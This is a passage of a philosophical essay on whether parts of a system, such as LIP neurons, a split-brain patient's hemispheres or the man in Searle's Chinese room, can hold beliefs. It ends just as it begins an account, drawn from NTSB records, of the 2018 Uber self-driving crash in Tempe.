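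The word "evidence" has a precise meaning when applied to x. If rightward and leftward motion are equally likely beforehand and equally strong, Bayes's rule gives the log odds in favour of "right" as 2vx/s². At the bound x = 1 the log odds are 2, so the odds are about 7.4 to one and the probability is 88 per cent, the same as the accuracy. Setting a bound therefore sets how probable an answer must be before the process stops. The arithmetic is the same as for the hollow mask, except that the evidence arrives bit by bit.

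According to Bogacz and colleagues, the step-by-step version of the model is a statistical test that George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently during the Second World War. The test requires the fewest observations on average of any procedure with the same error rates. The model also correctly predicts that people's reaction times in such tasks include a long tail of slow responses.

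### What happened when researchers silenced the cells

LIP cells might only reflect a decision that other areas make, so none of this shows that a monkey's decision depends on them. Katz, Yates and colleagues tested this in two monkeys by recording from LIP and MT and then silencing each area in turn (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016).

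The researchers first confirmed that the firing of single cells correlated with the monkeys' choices. When the stimulus was identical each time, LIP cells predicted the choice with an average score of 0.70, and MT cells with only 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then infused muscimol, a drug that stops nerve cells from firing, and used electrodes next to the needle to check that the cells had gone quiet. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5 per cent. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by only 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change, even though LIP cells had predicted the choices better. Silencing LIP did not make the monkeys favour one side either.

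The drug did have some effect in LIP. When the monkeys could choose freely between two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side, opposite the silenced hemisphere, about 9 per cent less often. But the design leaves some room for doubt about the main result. Katz and colleagues silenced a region of roughly 2.5 millimetres in radius, in one hemisphere only. Their main stimulus was a grid of drifting patches, and they used the classic dots in only two experiments, again without finding an impairment. They tested whether other areas were compensating, for instance by putting both targets on the affected side, and found no sign of it. They still accepted that LIP might normally contribute alongside other areas that can do the task without it.

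Later work supports that possibility. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in four monkeys. Two judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In most sessions the bias had nearly disappeared by 500 trials, although the cells were still silent. It also weakened over successive sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. Jeurissen and colleagues infer that other parts of the brain took over, though they do not know which. They suspect that Katz's team silenced only some of the relevant cells, and that the conspicuous patches gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over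 time.

Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". This is a fair answer to anyone who takes the 2016 result to show that LIP has no role in the decision. But they mainly found a bias, and any loss of sensitivity was inconsistent from one monkey to another. They compare the bias to a change in the prior probability of one answer, which in the drift-diffusion model means starting somewhere other than zero. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) gives the formula for this. With v, a and s still at 1, a process that starts at −0.5 is right 64 per cent of the time when the dots move right and 97 per cent when they move left. In the sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys started out about 60 per cent correct for the affected side and 80 to 100 per cent for the other. The numbers only illustrate how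 silencing could bias the weighing of evidence without stopping it. The intact LIP in the other hemisphere may also explain why sensitivity survived, since its cells carry evidence about both directions.

The bounds may lie outside LIP. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, activity in LIP cells built up more slowly and reached a firing rate more than a quarter higher before the monkey committed to a choice. This suggests that the bounds operate downstream of LIP. If so, LIP accumulates evidence but does not end the decision, and the drift-diffusion model describes a network spanning more than one area.

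These findings count against saying that the monkey judges the dots to be moving right because its LIP cells believe it. The monkey kept making judgments when those cells were silenced, and any bias lasted at most a few hundred trials. The findings don't count against the weaker claim that LIP has a belief of its own in addition to the monkey's, since silencing LIP might remove LIP's belief and leave the monkey's intact. Whether that claim makes sense is a philosophical question.

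### "Sort of" believing

In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), his reply to Bennett and Hacker, Dennett agrees that we should not attribute fully fledged belief to parts of the brain, but he thinks they can still "sort of" believe things. A young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without really understanding what a doctor is, or even what a father is. In the same way, Dennett says, an area of someone's brain can sort of believe that the door in front of them is open.

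Dennett thinks this is how we can explain a mind without assuming one. If we explained the monkey's decision by an inner agent that decides, we would start the kind of regress that Levy discusses, in which each agent needs another to explain it. Dennett's solution is to make each inner agent more stupid than the one it helps to explain. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes the method as dividing a system into subsystems with simpler tasks, and dividing those again, until a mere mechanism can do what is left. In the monkey's case, a population of LIP cells only has to add up signals for and against a target. An MT cell only has to fire more for one direction of motion than for others. A synapse only has to pass on a chemical signal, which we can explain without an inner agent.

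Dennett can stop the regress by saying that LIP cells sort of believe something, but saying only that they add up signals would stop it just as well. He therefore needs a separate reason to bring in belief.

Bennett and Hacker reply that his example of the child doesn't help him. The child says "Daddy is a doctor", and if someone asks where the doctor is, she points to her father's office. She meets some of the criteria for the belief and fails others, so it is right to say that she "sort of" believes it. Glock adds that she fully meets the criteria for simpler beliefs, such as that there is a toy car in the room. No part of a brain says anything, answers a question or points, so Bennett and Hacker think it cannot hold even a rudimentary belief. They joke that brains sort of believe things only in the way they are "sort of oceans", since there are brain waves. They also ask whether a sort-of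 belief would give part of a brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

The joke is unfair to the LIP recordings, because the firing of an LIP cell resembles making up one's mind far more than brain waves resemble the sea. The firing builds up faster when the evidence is better, it comes before the choice, and when the monkey chooses wrongly, it matches the wrong choice. Dennett is right that this resemblance is worth investigating, but Bennett and Hacker are right that the firing doesn't resemble anything we would count as showing a belief. They challenge Dennett to propose a decisive experiment to show that a child's prefrontal cortex sort of believes the cat is under the sofa. The LIP experiments don't meet a challenge of this kind, because we can report all their results by saying when the cells fire and what happens when they are prevented from firing.

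Glock argues that Dennett faces a dilemma in explaining what "sort of believes" means. If he explains it with other psychological words, such as "sort of judges", those words need the same explanation. If he means that a process in part of the brain causes the whole animal to believe something, the claim is clear, but it uses "believes" as a figure of speech we could do without, transferring the word from the whole animal to a part and from an effect to its cause.

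Dennett's best response is probably to accept the second option and deny that a bare description of the cells is enough. A list of firing rates would leave out what the firing does for the animal. "It adds up evidence about the dots" describes what the firing does, and the same could be true of other cells that took over the job. Balderas Rosas calls this kind of explanation, which appeals to the functions of subsystems, the design stance, and distinguishes it from the intentional stance, which appeals to beliefs and desires. The description is useful because of the words "adds up", and "believes" contributes nothing further. Dennett would also have to accept that experiments can refute him. If "LIP sort of decides" means that activity in LIP causes the monkey to decide, the 2016 results are evidence against it, and the 2022 results support only a weaker version in which LIP is one of several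 contributors.

### Whether a shared equation makes a shared belief

Literalists like Figdor think "sort of" concedes too much. Bennett and Hacker had complained that psychological words applied to the brain, unlike "current" in the theory of electricity, do not belong to a theory with precise mathematical laws. Figdor replies in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that some now do, citing a model of learning from reward and the predictive-coding model of perception. When one quantitative model fits both people and simpler things, she takes this as evidence that the psychological verb refers to the same capacity in both.

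Predictive-processing theorists use the term "surprisal" for a mismatch between a predicted signal in the brain and the actual one. Figdor says they should simply call it surprise, because in both brains and people there is a discrepancy between what was expected and what was observed. In her chapter *The Nonsense View*, she also maintains that neuroscientists who know of Bennett and Hacker's criticism do not endorse it. Glock says that many do, though the number who endorse it would not settle whether it is right.

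Glock's main objection is that Figdor assumes what she has to prove. Whether a neuron expects or observes anything is in dispute, so she cannot use those words to show that it is surprised. He argues that if we describe the neuron in neutral terms, it shares only a mathematical form with the person. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without deliberately following them. He adds that such formal likenesses occur throughout the physical world, so Figdor risks having to ascribe a mind to everything.

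The comparison with planets isn't quite fair, because something in LIP rises and falls much as x does and varies with the direction of the dots, whereas nothing in a planet tracks its orbit. But Glock's point about form is correct, and the drift-diffusion model illustrates it better. The position of a grain of pollen in a slow current of water, jostled by the molecules around it, obeys the same equation, with v as the speed of the current. If the grain starts halfway between two sticky walls, and v, a and s are all 1, it will stick to the downstream wall 88 per cent of the time, after 0.76 seconds on average. Yet the grain is not weighing evidence. To count as evidence, x has to carry information about something else, and some further process has to use that information.

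But a system can meet even these further conditions without being a believer. In *hunchback promoters can readout morphogenetic positional information in less than a minute* (2019), Desponds, Vergassola and Walczak apply the same mathematics to the fruit fly embryo. Early in development, each nucleus has to follow either the plan for the front of the body or the plan for the rear. A protein called Bicoid is more concentrated towards the front. The gene *hunchback* has a promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls whether the gene is active, with six sites where Bicoid can attach. In the model, each attachment or detachment changes the log of a likelihood ratio between two "hypotheses" about the concentration, and the process ends when this quantity reaches K or −K. The physicists accept an error rate of 32 per cent, so K is log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, compared with 2 for the dots in the example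 above. In one of the early cycles, a nucleus has only 270 seconds. It can finish in time if it stops as soon as there is enough evidence, whereas sampling for a fixed time would take about 40 minutes to be as accurate near the border between the two regions.

Desponds and colleagues offer a theoretical model and do not claim to have observed a promoter computing a ratio. If they are right, the promoter's activity carries information about where the nucleus is, and the embryo uses that information. Figdor could say that the promoter literally decides, and there would be little to object to as long as "decides" means only accumulating evidence up to a bound. It would still be strange to say that the promoter believes it is near the front of a fly, because its state settles only one yes-or-no question and it has no other beliefs or desires for this "belief" to combine with.

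The equation also leaves open what the belief would be about. Jeurissen and colleagues note that we can describe the decision in both of their tasks as one about which target is more likely to bring a reward. The activity of an LIP cell, and any values of x, v and a, therefore fit "the dots are moving right", "the right-hand target will pay" and "look right" equally well. We can find out which it is by testing the monkey. If the experimenters began to reward it for looking left when the dots moved right, it could presumably learn to do so. It would still see the dots moving right, but the cells for the left-hand target would now fire instead. The drift-diffusion model could fit its choices as well as before.

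## Split-brain patients and the beliefs of a hemisphere

Unlike a patch of LIP, which does one small job, a cerebral hemisphere does a great many, and in a few people surgeons have largely separated the two hemispheres. *Visions of the Split Brain* (Corballis, 2010) reports that in the 1960s two neurosurgeons in Los Angeles, Phillip Vogel and Joseph Bogen, decided to treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main fibre tracts between the hemispheres. By far the largest of these is the corpus callosum, which *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) says has about 250 million nerve fibres. Some early operations also cut smaller tracts, but the hemispheres always stay connected through structures deeper in the brain.

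The patients seemed remarkably unaffected. They said they felt unchanged, and Bogen spoke of their "social ordinariness", according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers from both sides of the current dispute. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found the operation's effects by giving information to one hemisphere at a time.

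They could do this because the nerves from the eyes send information from each side of the point a person is looking at first to the opposite hemisphere. If she stares at a dot and a picture appears to the left of it, too briefly for her to move her eyes, only the right hemisphere receives the picture directly. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Touch is divided in a similar way. If someone puts a comb in a patient's left hand while her eyes are closed, she can't say what it is, but if told to use it she will run it through her hair.

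### The chicken claw and the snow scene

In Gazzaniga's best-known experiment, a chicken claw appeared on the patient's right and a snow scene on his left, so his left hemisphere received the claw and his right hemisphere the snow. The patient then used each hand to choose a related picture from a set of cards. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* adds that both hemispheres could see all the cards. The patient's right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel.

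Gazzaniga then asked the patient why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. In Gazzaniga's account, on a page of The Planetary Society, the patient answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". *Creative brains* points out that the patient could have said he didn't know. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations of the person's actions from whatever information it has.

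Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a similar explanation from a patient they call TJ. She was trying to copy patterns with coloured cubes and could not arrange even four of them into a square with her right hand. She said something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly copied most of the patterns with her left hand. This is an anecdote, since she made only two attempts with her right hand, but bad eyesight can't explain her failure when she did so well with her left.

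Split-brain patients are the hardest human case for the view that only whole agents hold beliefs. The man's choice of the shovel with his left hand suggests that he believes he saw a snow scene, but what he says suggests that he doesn't. The child who "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor has a patchy grasp of the idea, whereas each of the man's two sets of responses makes good sense by itself. The conflict disappears if we say that his right hemisphere knows about the snow and his left doesn't.

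The hemispheres can even seem to conflict. In a passage quoted by the University of Notre Dame, the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes what happens if the word "pencil" appears on one side and "toothbrush" on the other, and the patient has to find the matching object with both hands behind a screen. The right hand picks up the pencil and discards it while the left hand is still searching for it, and the left hand rejects the toothbrush that the right hand is looking for. A hemisphere that guides a hand in this way comes much closer than a neuron to satisfying the behavioural premise.

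A defender of the whole-agent view can reply that a hemisphere has no hands, so the patient does the pointing. As a description of pointing, this matches ordinary speech and is hard to fault. But one reason we say that Mary, and not some part of her, thinks it is raining is that her answers and plans fit with her carrying an umbrella. In the experiments, the patient's answers and actions do not fit together in this way, so we lose that reason for attributing the belief to the whole patient.

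### What the attribution predicts

Bennett and Hacker say that Sperry and Gazzaniga only redescribe the odd behaviour of split-brain patients when they say that one hemisphere knows what the other doesn't. The cut between the hemispheres, together with their different functions, partly explains why abilities that normally go together no longer do, and in Bennett and Hacker's view nobody yet has a fuller explanation. They think that saying a hemisphere knows or understands something adds nothing to the explanation and hides what is still unexplained.

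Attributing a belief to a hemisphere doesn't tell us how it recognises snow, but it does help us predict what the patient will do. If something in the patient has recognised a snow scene, we can predict that the left hand will choose a shovel rather than a lawnmower. We couldn't predict this if we knew only that signals from the left of the visual field reach the areas that control that hand. We would also expect the left hand to manage other tasks that depend on what the picture shows. In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) report that patients can match pictures on the left with spoken or written words and with related objects, and can remember the pictures for later comparison, even though they can't name them.

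This is a reason to talk of recognition, but not yet to attribute it to the hemisphere. We could instead say that the patient recognised the snow but can show it only with his left hand. To decide between these descriptions, we need a prediction that follows from only one of them.

One possible test for a single thinker is whether the two pieces of information combine. When researchers showed the words "bow" and "arrow" to different hemispheres of a patient called JW, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as it might if one mind had combined the words. When the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never a hot dog. Volz and colleagues explain both drawings by supposing that the left hemisphere has some control over the left hand, with each hemisphere drawing its own word. Someone who had read both words would probably have thought of the food, so the second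 drawing is what we would expect if no single thinker had both.

A second prediction is that if knowledge of a picture shown on the left belongs to the right hemisphere alone, the patient should do well when answering with his left hand and badly when answering with his right hand or aloud. This prediction could turn out to be false, so attributing the knowledge to the right hemisphere does more than rename results we already have.

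### Answering with either hand

Textbooks long treated the second prediction as established, although it rested on qualitative observations that could not show whether the effect was absolute or merely large (Oxford University Press, 2017). The psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues therefore tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery, and published the results in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017).

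As expected, the patients couldn't compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they did much better than chance at reporting its location, orientation and identity. The results were the same whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even when they were confident of their answers. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

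The side where a stimulus appeared still mattered. De Haan and colleagues report that one of Pinto's patients was better at matching pictures with each other when they appeared on the left and at matching pictures with words when they appeared on the right, however he answered. They also say that every patient tested so far can detect and locate things across the whole visual field. When patients in the early studies said they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they saw something they couldn't identify.

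Volz and colleagues dispute both the results and what follows from them. As they read the experiments, the patient could report the location of a stimulus with the "wrong" hand or aloud, but not its identity, whereas Pinto's team claims the patient could report both. Volz and colleagues also think that one hemisphere can inform the other by cross-cueing, for instance with tiny movements of the eyes or face. A patient called LB could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one "stood out". Pinto's team replies that cross-cueing should take time, and that when patients pointed to a stimulus, they were about as fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues answer that the patients had many years to practise, and that Pinto's team did not report reaction times for the spoken answers.

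LB's counting could be one thinker finding out what another knows, or a single thinker prompting his own memory. People run through the alphabet to recall a name, and nobody takes this to show that there are two of them. The same doubt arises about Joe, another patient, who guessed a number aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. De Haan and colleagues suggest that he may have known the number all along and had trouble saying it.

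The patients' failure to compare what they see on the left and right is harder to reconcile with the idea that each patient is a single believer. In one study that de Haan and colleagues describe, patients could identify a letter on either side with either hand, but mostly couldn't say whether a letter on the left matched one on the right. A person who believes that there is an A on the left and an A on the right can conclude that the letters are the same. If the patient can't draw this conclusion, at least one of the two states lacks the inferential role that we expect of a belief. The patient may be unable to draw it because the remaining connections between the hemispheres can't carry enough detail when both letters matter at once.

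Pinto and Volz disagree mainly about consciousness, and a person can believe something without being conscious of it at the time. But their results also bear on belief. To the extent that a patient can say what appeared on his left, the information is not confined to his right hemisphere, and there is less reason to attribute the belief to that hemisphere rather than to him.

### One centimetre of fibres

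Surgeons now rarely cut the whole corpus callosum, but Bekir and colleagues tested three new patients with a completely cut callosum and found the classic effects. In one task, the experimenter touched a finger and the patient had to indicate the same spot with either that hand or the other. One patient, TJ, was right 26 times out of 26 with the same hand and 4 times out of 30 with the other. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, although she had correctly located touches on that hand when responding with it.

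Bekir and colleagues say they found no sign of the unity that Pinto's team reported, which seems a little strong. Their visual test required a spoken answer, so it did not repeat Pinto's comparison between the hands, and they recommend adding left-hand answers. They also ran few trials. One of the three patients correctly named three of the five objects in his left hand, when guessing would have given one, and they counted this as chance because it narrowly missed statistical significance.

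Their more surprising result came from a fourth patient, BT. His surgeon had meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre of the splenium, the callosum's rear part. Anatomists had thought this part mainly carries visual information, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to fail the non-visual tasks. Instead he located touches across hands 10 times out of 10, named four of five objects in his left hand, and copied every pattern with both hands. He also judged correctly, 9 times out of 10, whether the same number of fingers was held up on each side of him.

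Brain scans are consistent with this. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with some rear fibres left, but not after a complete cut. The deeper connections were intact in all four patients Bekir and colleagues tested, so those connections alone can't account for BT's results.

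BT is a single case, and nobody tested him until nearly six years after his operation. Other patients with only the splenium left had shown some deficits within months of surgery, so his brain may have learned to send other kinds of information through the remaining fibres. That would make the result more interesting for the question of belief, because it would mean the hemispheres can recover their unity without recovering their old connections.

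### Counting believers

In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971), Nagel asked how many minds a split-brain patient has and concluded that no whole number fits. He rejected the view that the only mind is in the left hemisphere and the left hand responds automatically, because he thought the left hand's responses were too intelligent for that. The patient acts as one person outside the laboratory, which counts against two minds. If a second mind appears only during experiments, we have to explain how flashing pictures on a screen creates it. And if there is just one mind with divided contents, it is hard to understand how a single subject could attend to both words and never put them together. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes a passage in which Nagel says that the idea of "a single subject of experience and action" is in trouble.

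De Haan and colleagues take him to suggest a fraction, such as one and a half first-person perspectives. His conclusion can also mean that minds are not the kind of thing we can always count, which is easier to accept. De Haan and colleagues also mention the possibility of two agents who share some experiences and decisions but not others.

They also propose a way to look for two agents. An experimenter would ask the patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something, while a scanner records activity in each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres choose independently and at random, they will agree in about five of twenty trials. Agreement in every trial would suggest a single choice, though signals between the hemispheres through the deeper connections might also produce it.

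We can describe the shovel patient's beliefs without deciding how many minds he has. He learned most of what he believes, such as his own name, before the operation, and both hands and his speech presumably reflect it. The snow scene is an exception, because it guides his left hand but not his explanation or, apparently, his reasoning about the chicken. We can therefore treat him as one believer about nearly everything and still say that his right hemisphere has information about the snow that he, as the person answering questions, does not.

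Bennett and Hacker could accept much of this. They say elsewhere in their reply that our use of psychological words depends on regularities in behaviour, and that if smiles and scowls alternated rapidly for no reason, we could no longer use some of those words. They could say that the experiments remove such a regularity, so that neither "he believes it was snow" nor "he doesn't" is quite right. This seems a better answer than their charge of redescription. But it makes the unity of a believer depend partly on how much information passes between parts of the brain and how freely the rest of the system can use it. TJ and BT each have two hemispheres that can guide a hand. In her case there is some reason to say that the right hemisphere knows what the speaking patient does not. In his, with a centimetre of fibres left, the tests gave no such reason.

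## Searle's Chinese room and the reply that the whole system understands

In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, a whole person, rather than a hemisphere, is part of a larger system, a kind of computer made of rules and paper. Searle devised it to test what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them too. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

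Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a reader knows he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions because it had a "script", a store of general information about restaurants.

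In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the people outside get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands, and to a reader outside both sets of answers are equally good.

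Yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, and he insists that his understanding is zero, not merely partial. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program has syntax, which is rules for handling symbols by their shape, but no semantics, or meaning. Searle accepts that machines can think. He regards brains as machines that do, and he allows that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think as well. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people accept that language models can pass for human in conversation but deny, as Searle would, that this makes them intelligent.

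The man in the room has many beliefs, such as that he is in a room and that one squiggle should follow another, but none of them is about what the messages mean. His case differs from that of a neuron or a patch of cortex, where the doubt was whether the part could believe anything at all.

### From the man to the system

The systems reply is that the man in the room is one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this as a charge that Searle's example makes us focus on the wrong agent.

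An older example makes the reply seem natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing wrote in 1948 about a chess program that a person could carry out on paper. The person doesn't need to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stand for moves. If the program plays well, it would be odd to judge its chess by asking her what she knows about the game.

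Inferring that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't would be a fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. A library is heavy even though every sheet of paper in it is light. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland write, "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does." The reverse mistake, the fallacy of division, is assuming that what is true of the whole must be true of its parts, for example that each sheet must be heavy because the library is. Either inference can still reach a true conclusion, as when someone infers that a table is wooden because all its parts are, but understanding does not seem to carry over between parts and wholes in this way.

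Whether Searle needs the inference depends on how we state his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version without it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

This argument is valid and doesn't infer anything about the whole from a part. The difficulty is in the second premise. The man couldn't produce a single answer without the rule book and the paper, so arguably the man, the book and the paper run the program together. If they do, his ignorance supports the premise only if we infer from it that the whole is ignorant too, and the original story does need that fallacious step.

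Supporters of strong AI had not been clear about what was supposed to do the understanding. Schank credited the computer with understanding in the title of one paper and the program in its text. Murray Shanahan, a more recent writer on AI, has had to distinguish a bare language model from the larger system around it.

### The man who memorises the rules

Searle answers with a new version of the story, in which the man memorizes all the rules and symbols, does every calculation in his head and leaves the room. The system now has no part outside him, but he still doesn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle can say that the man himself runs the program, so the second premise no longer depends on a fallacy of composition.

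Searle then argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is now just a part of the man. This is an inference from whole to part, and without further support it is a fallacy of division. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that something inside the man might understand Chinese although he doesn't, just as modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball.

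Bennett and Hacker would reject Copeland's example, since in their view nothing in the brain solves equations. Their principle that only a whole person can understand a language would also give Searle the support he needs, because it implies that no part of the man can understand Chinese when he doesn't. But Searle can't use this principle, because he thinks that brains understand things, and a brain is only part of a human being.

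Searle also argues that the part of the man that deals with English knows "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that deals with Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, but the two sides disagree about whether anything in him knows more than that.

The memorising story therefore refutes the claim that whatever runs the program comes to understand Chinese. It does not refute the weaker claim that running the program might create a mind, distinct from the man, that understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weaker claim the virtual mind reply.

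### Two sets of beliefs in one body

The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the rules to someone with multiple personalities. One set of beliefs is his own, and the other belongs to whoever is answering in Chinese. Searle sees no grounds for believing in the second set except that the answers would fool a native speaker, and he has just questioned whether that is enough. He adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand things, because we can also describe digestion as running a program.

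Cole offers some grounds for this by imagining a fuller conversation. Schank's program answered a few questions about other people in restaurants, but a program that could pass for a person would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers wouldn't be about the man, and his memories and tastes wouldn't influence them. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, giving a different life story and denying that it knew any Chinese.

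Suppose the man hates fish, but the Chinese answers describe a childhood by a river and a love of eel. If we ask in Chinese, "What would you like for dinner?", we should expect "eel". We predict this from the earlier Chinese answers, not from anything the man believes. The states behind those answers also combine with one another, as beliefs do.

This support doesn't depend on wanting to save the systems reply, but it supports only the conclusion that if anyone believes what the Chinese answers say, it isn't the man. A novelist can write letters from two characters who contradict each other, and we don't conclude that two more people exist. But her letters make sense because she understands them, while the man's understanding can't explain why the Chinese answers make sense.

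Searle would credit the programmers, since he thinks any meaning in a computer's symbols exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. That is plausible for a restaurant script but less so for an unrestricted conversation, because the programmers can't have foreseen every question. Something in the program and its records must keep the answers consistent, though it may not amount to belief.

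Split-brain patients are a partial precedent, since the snow scene guided one patient's left hand but not his speech. But the patient's right hemisphere works without instructions from the left, while the man must carry out every step of the Chinese program himself. Searle emphasizes the man's role, saying that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one.

Cole replies to that as well, by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. He would still understand English and not Chinese, because what his neurons know is irrelevant to what he knows. Levy's point about regress implies that an explanation of understanding has to end in parts that don't understand. If so, we would expect the man not to understand Chinese even if his work did produce a mind that does. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, finds it implausible that such an understanding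 could exist without affecting the man's own consciousness. But our sense of what is plausible is a weak guide to what would be true of a man who could memorise a program that size.

A more serious difference from the split-brain case is that the Chinese answers lead only to more answers, whereas the snow scene led the patient to pick out a shovel. The man might write in Chinese that he is starving and would love some eel, then walk past a restaurant that serves it.

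Defenders of the robot reply propose putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He calls himself the robot's homunculus, though unlike the usual kind he doesn't know what is going on. He is again only part of the system, and memorising the rule book wouldn't make him the whole of it, because the robot's body would still not be part of him. Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like us, we would rationally believe that it had a mind, but he thinks we would give up this belief if we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he didn't understand. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the head may be the wrong kind of connection between a robot's symbols and the world, and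 that this doesn't show that every other kind would fail.

Searle says we could treat the stomach's digestion as information if we liked. But we would have to invent the meaning ourselves after each meal, whereas a Chinese speaker can ask the system something new and understand the answer without knowing how the system works. This is a reason to treat the two differently, but it is based on behaviour, and Searle denies that behaviour is enough. The idea of a second set of beliefs has enough support that Searle can't use the man's ignorance to rule it out, but not enough to show that the second set exists.

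### Searle's brain and Bennett and Hacker's animal

Bennett and Hacker agree with Searle that running a program doesn't amount to understanding. They say a computer doesn't grasp concepts or follow rules, while Searle says a program lacks the brain's power to produce understanding. He compares the program to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet.

*Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) explains that Searle takes mental states to be features of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of many water molecules together but not of any single one. So he accepts that a whole can have a property that none of its parts has. His deeper objection to the systems reply must be that a man with some paper is the wrong kind of whole, because it is neither a brain nor something with equivalent powers.

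Bennett and Hacker deny that the brain is conscious and ask what experiment could show that it is. They argue that neuroscientists could discover only that certain brain states go together with the animal's being conscious. We could agree to call a brain conscious whenever its owner is, but they see no use for this way of talking. They conclude that the disagreement is about concepts, not facts.

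Searle treats it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for mental states. Humphries notes in *Do Brains Think?* that Bennett and Hacker look for causally necessary conditions for consciousness, while Searle insists on sufficient ones. But a sufficient cause of understanding need not be the thing that understands, just as pressing a button can be enough to make a bell ring even though the button itself doesn't ring. The philosopher Margaret Boden makes this distinction by calling the brain the "causal basis" of intelligence and not its bearer.

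Searle could answer that he relies on the comparison with liquidity, and doesn't infer that the brain understands from the fact that it causes understanding. With water, though, we can check which thing is liquid, because the water pours and the glass doesn't. Searle would need a similar way to tell a brain that understands English from a person who understands it because of her brain, and on this point Bennett and Hacker have the better case.

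People who are more hopeful about machines are likewise divided over whether a brain can understand. Boden thinks a robot might be able to refer to hamburgers, but she says that people, not brains, understand English. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, but they seem open to the idea that a computer that works more like a brain could understand, and they readily say that a whole brain understands English.

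## What a self-driving car's modules registered before a fatal crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. Investigators could therefore check what passed between the parts of a real machine, which nobody can do for the imaginary Chinese room. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the public docket of evidence, describes the software.

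### From sensors to brakes

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

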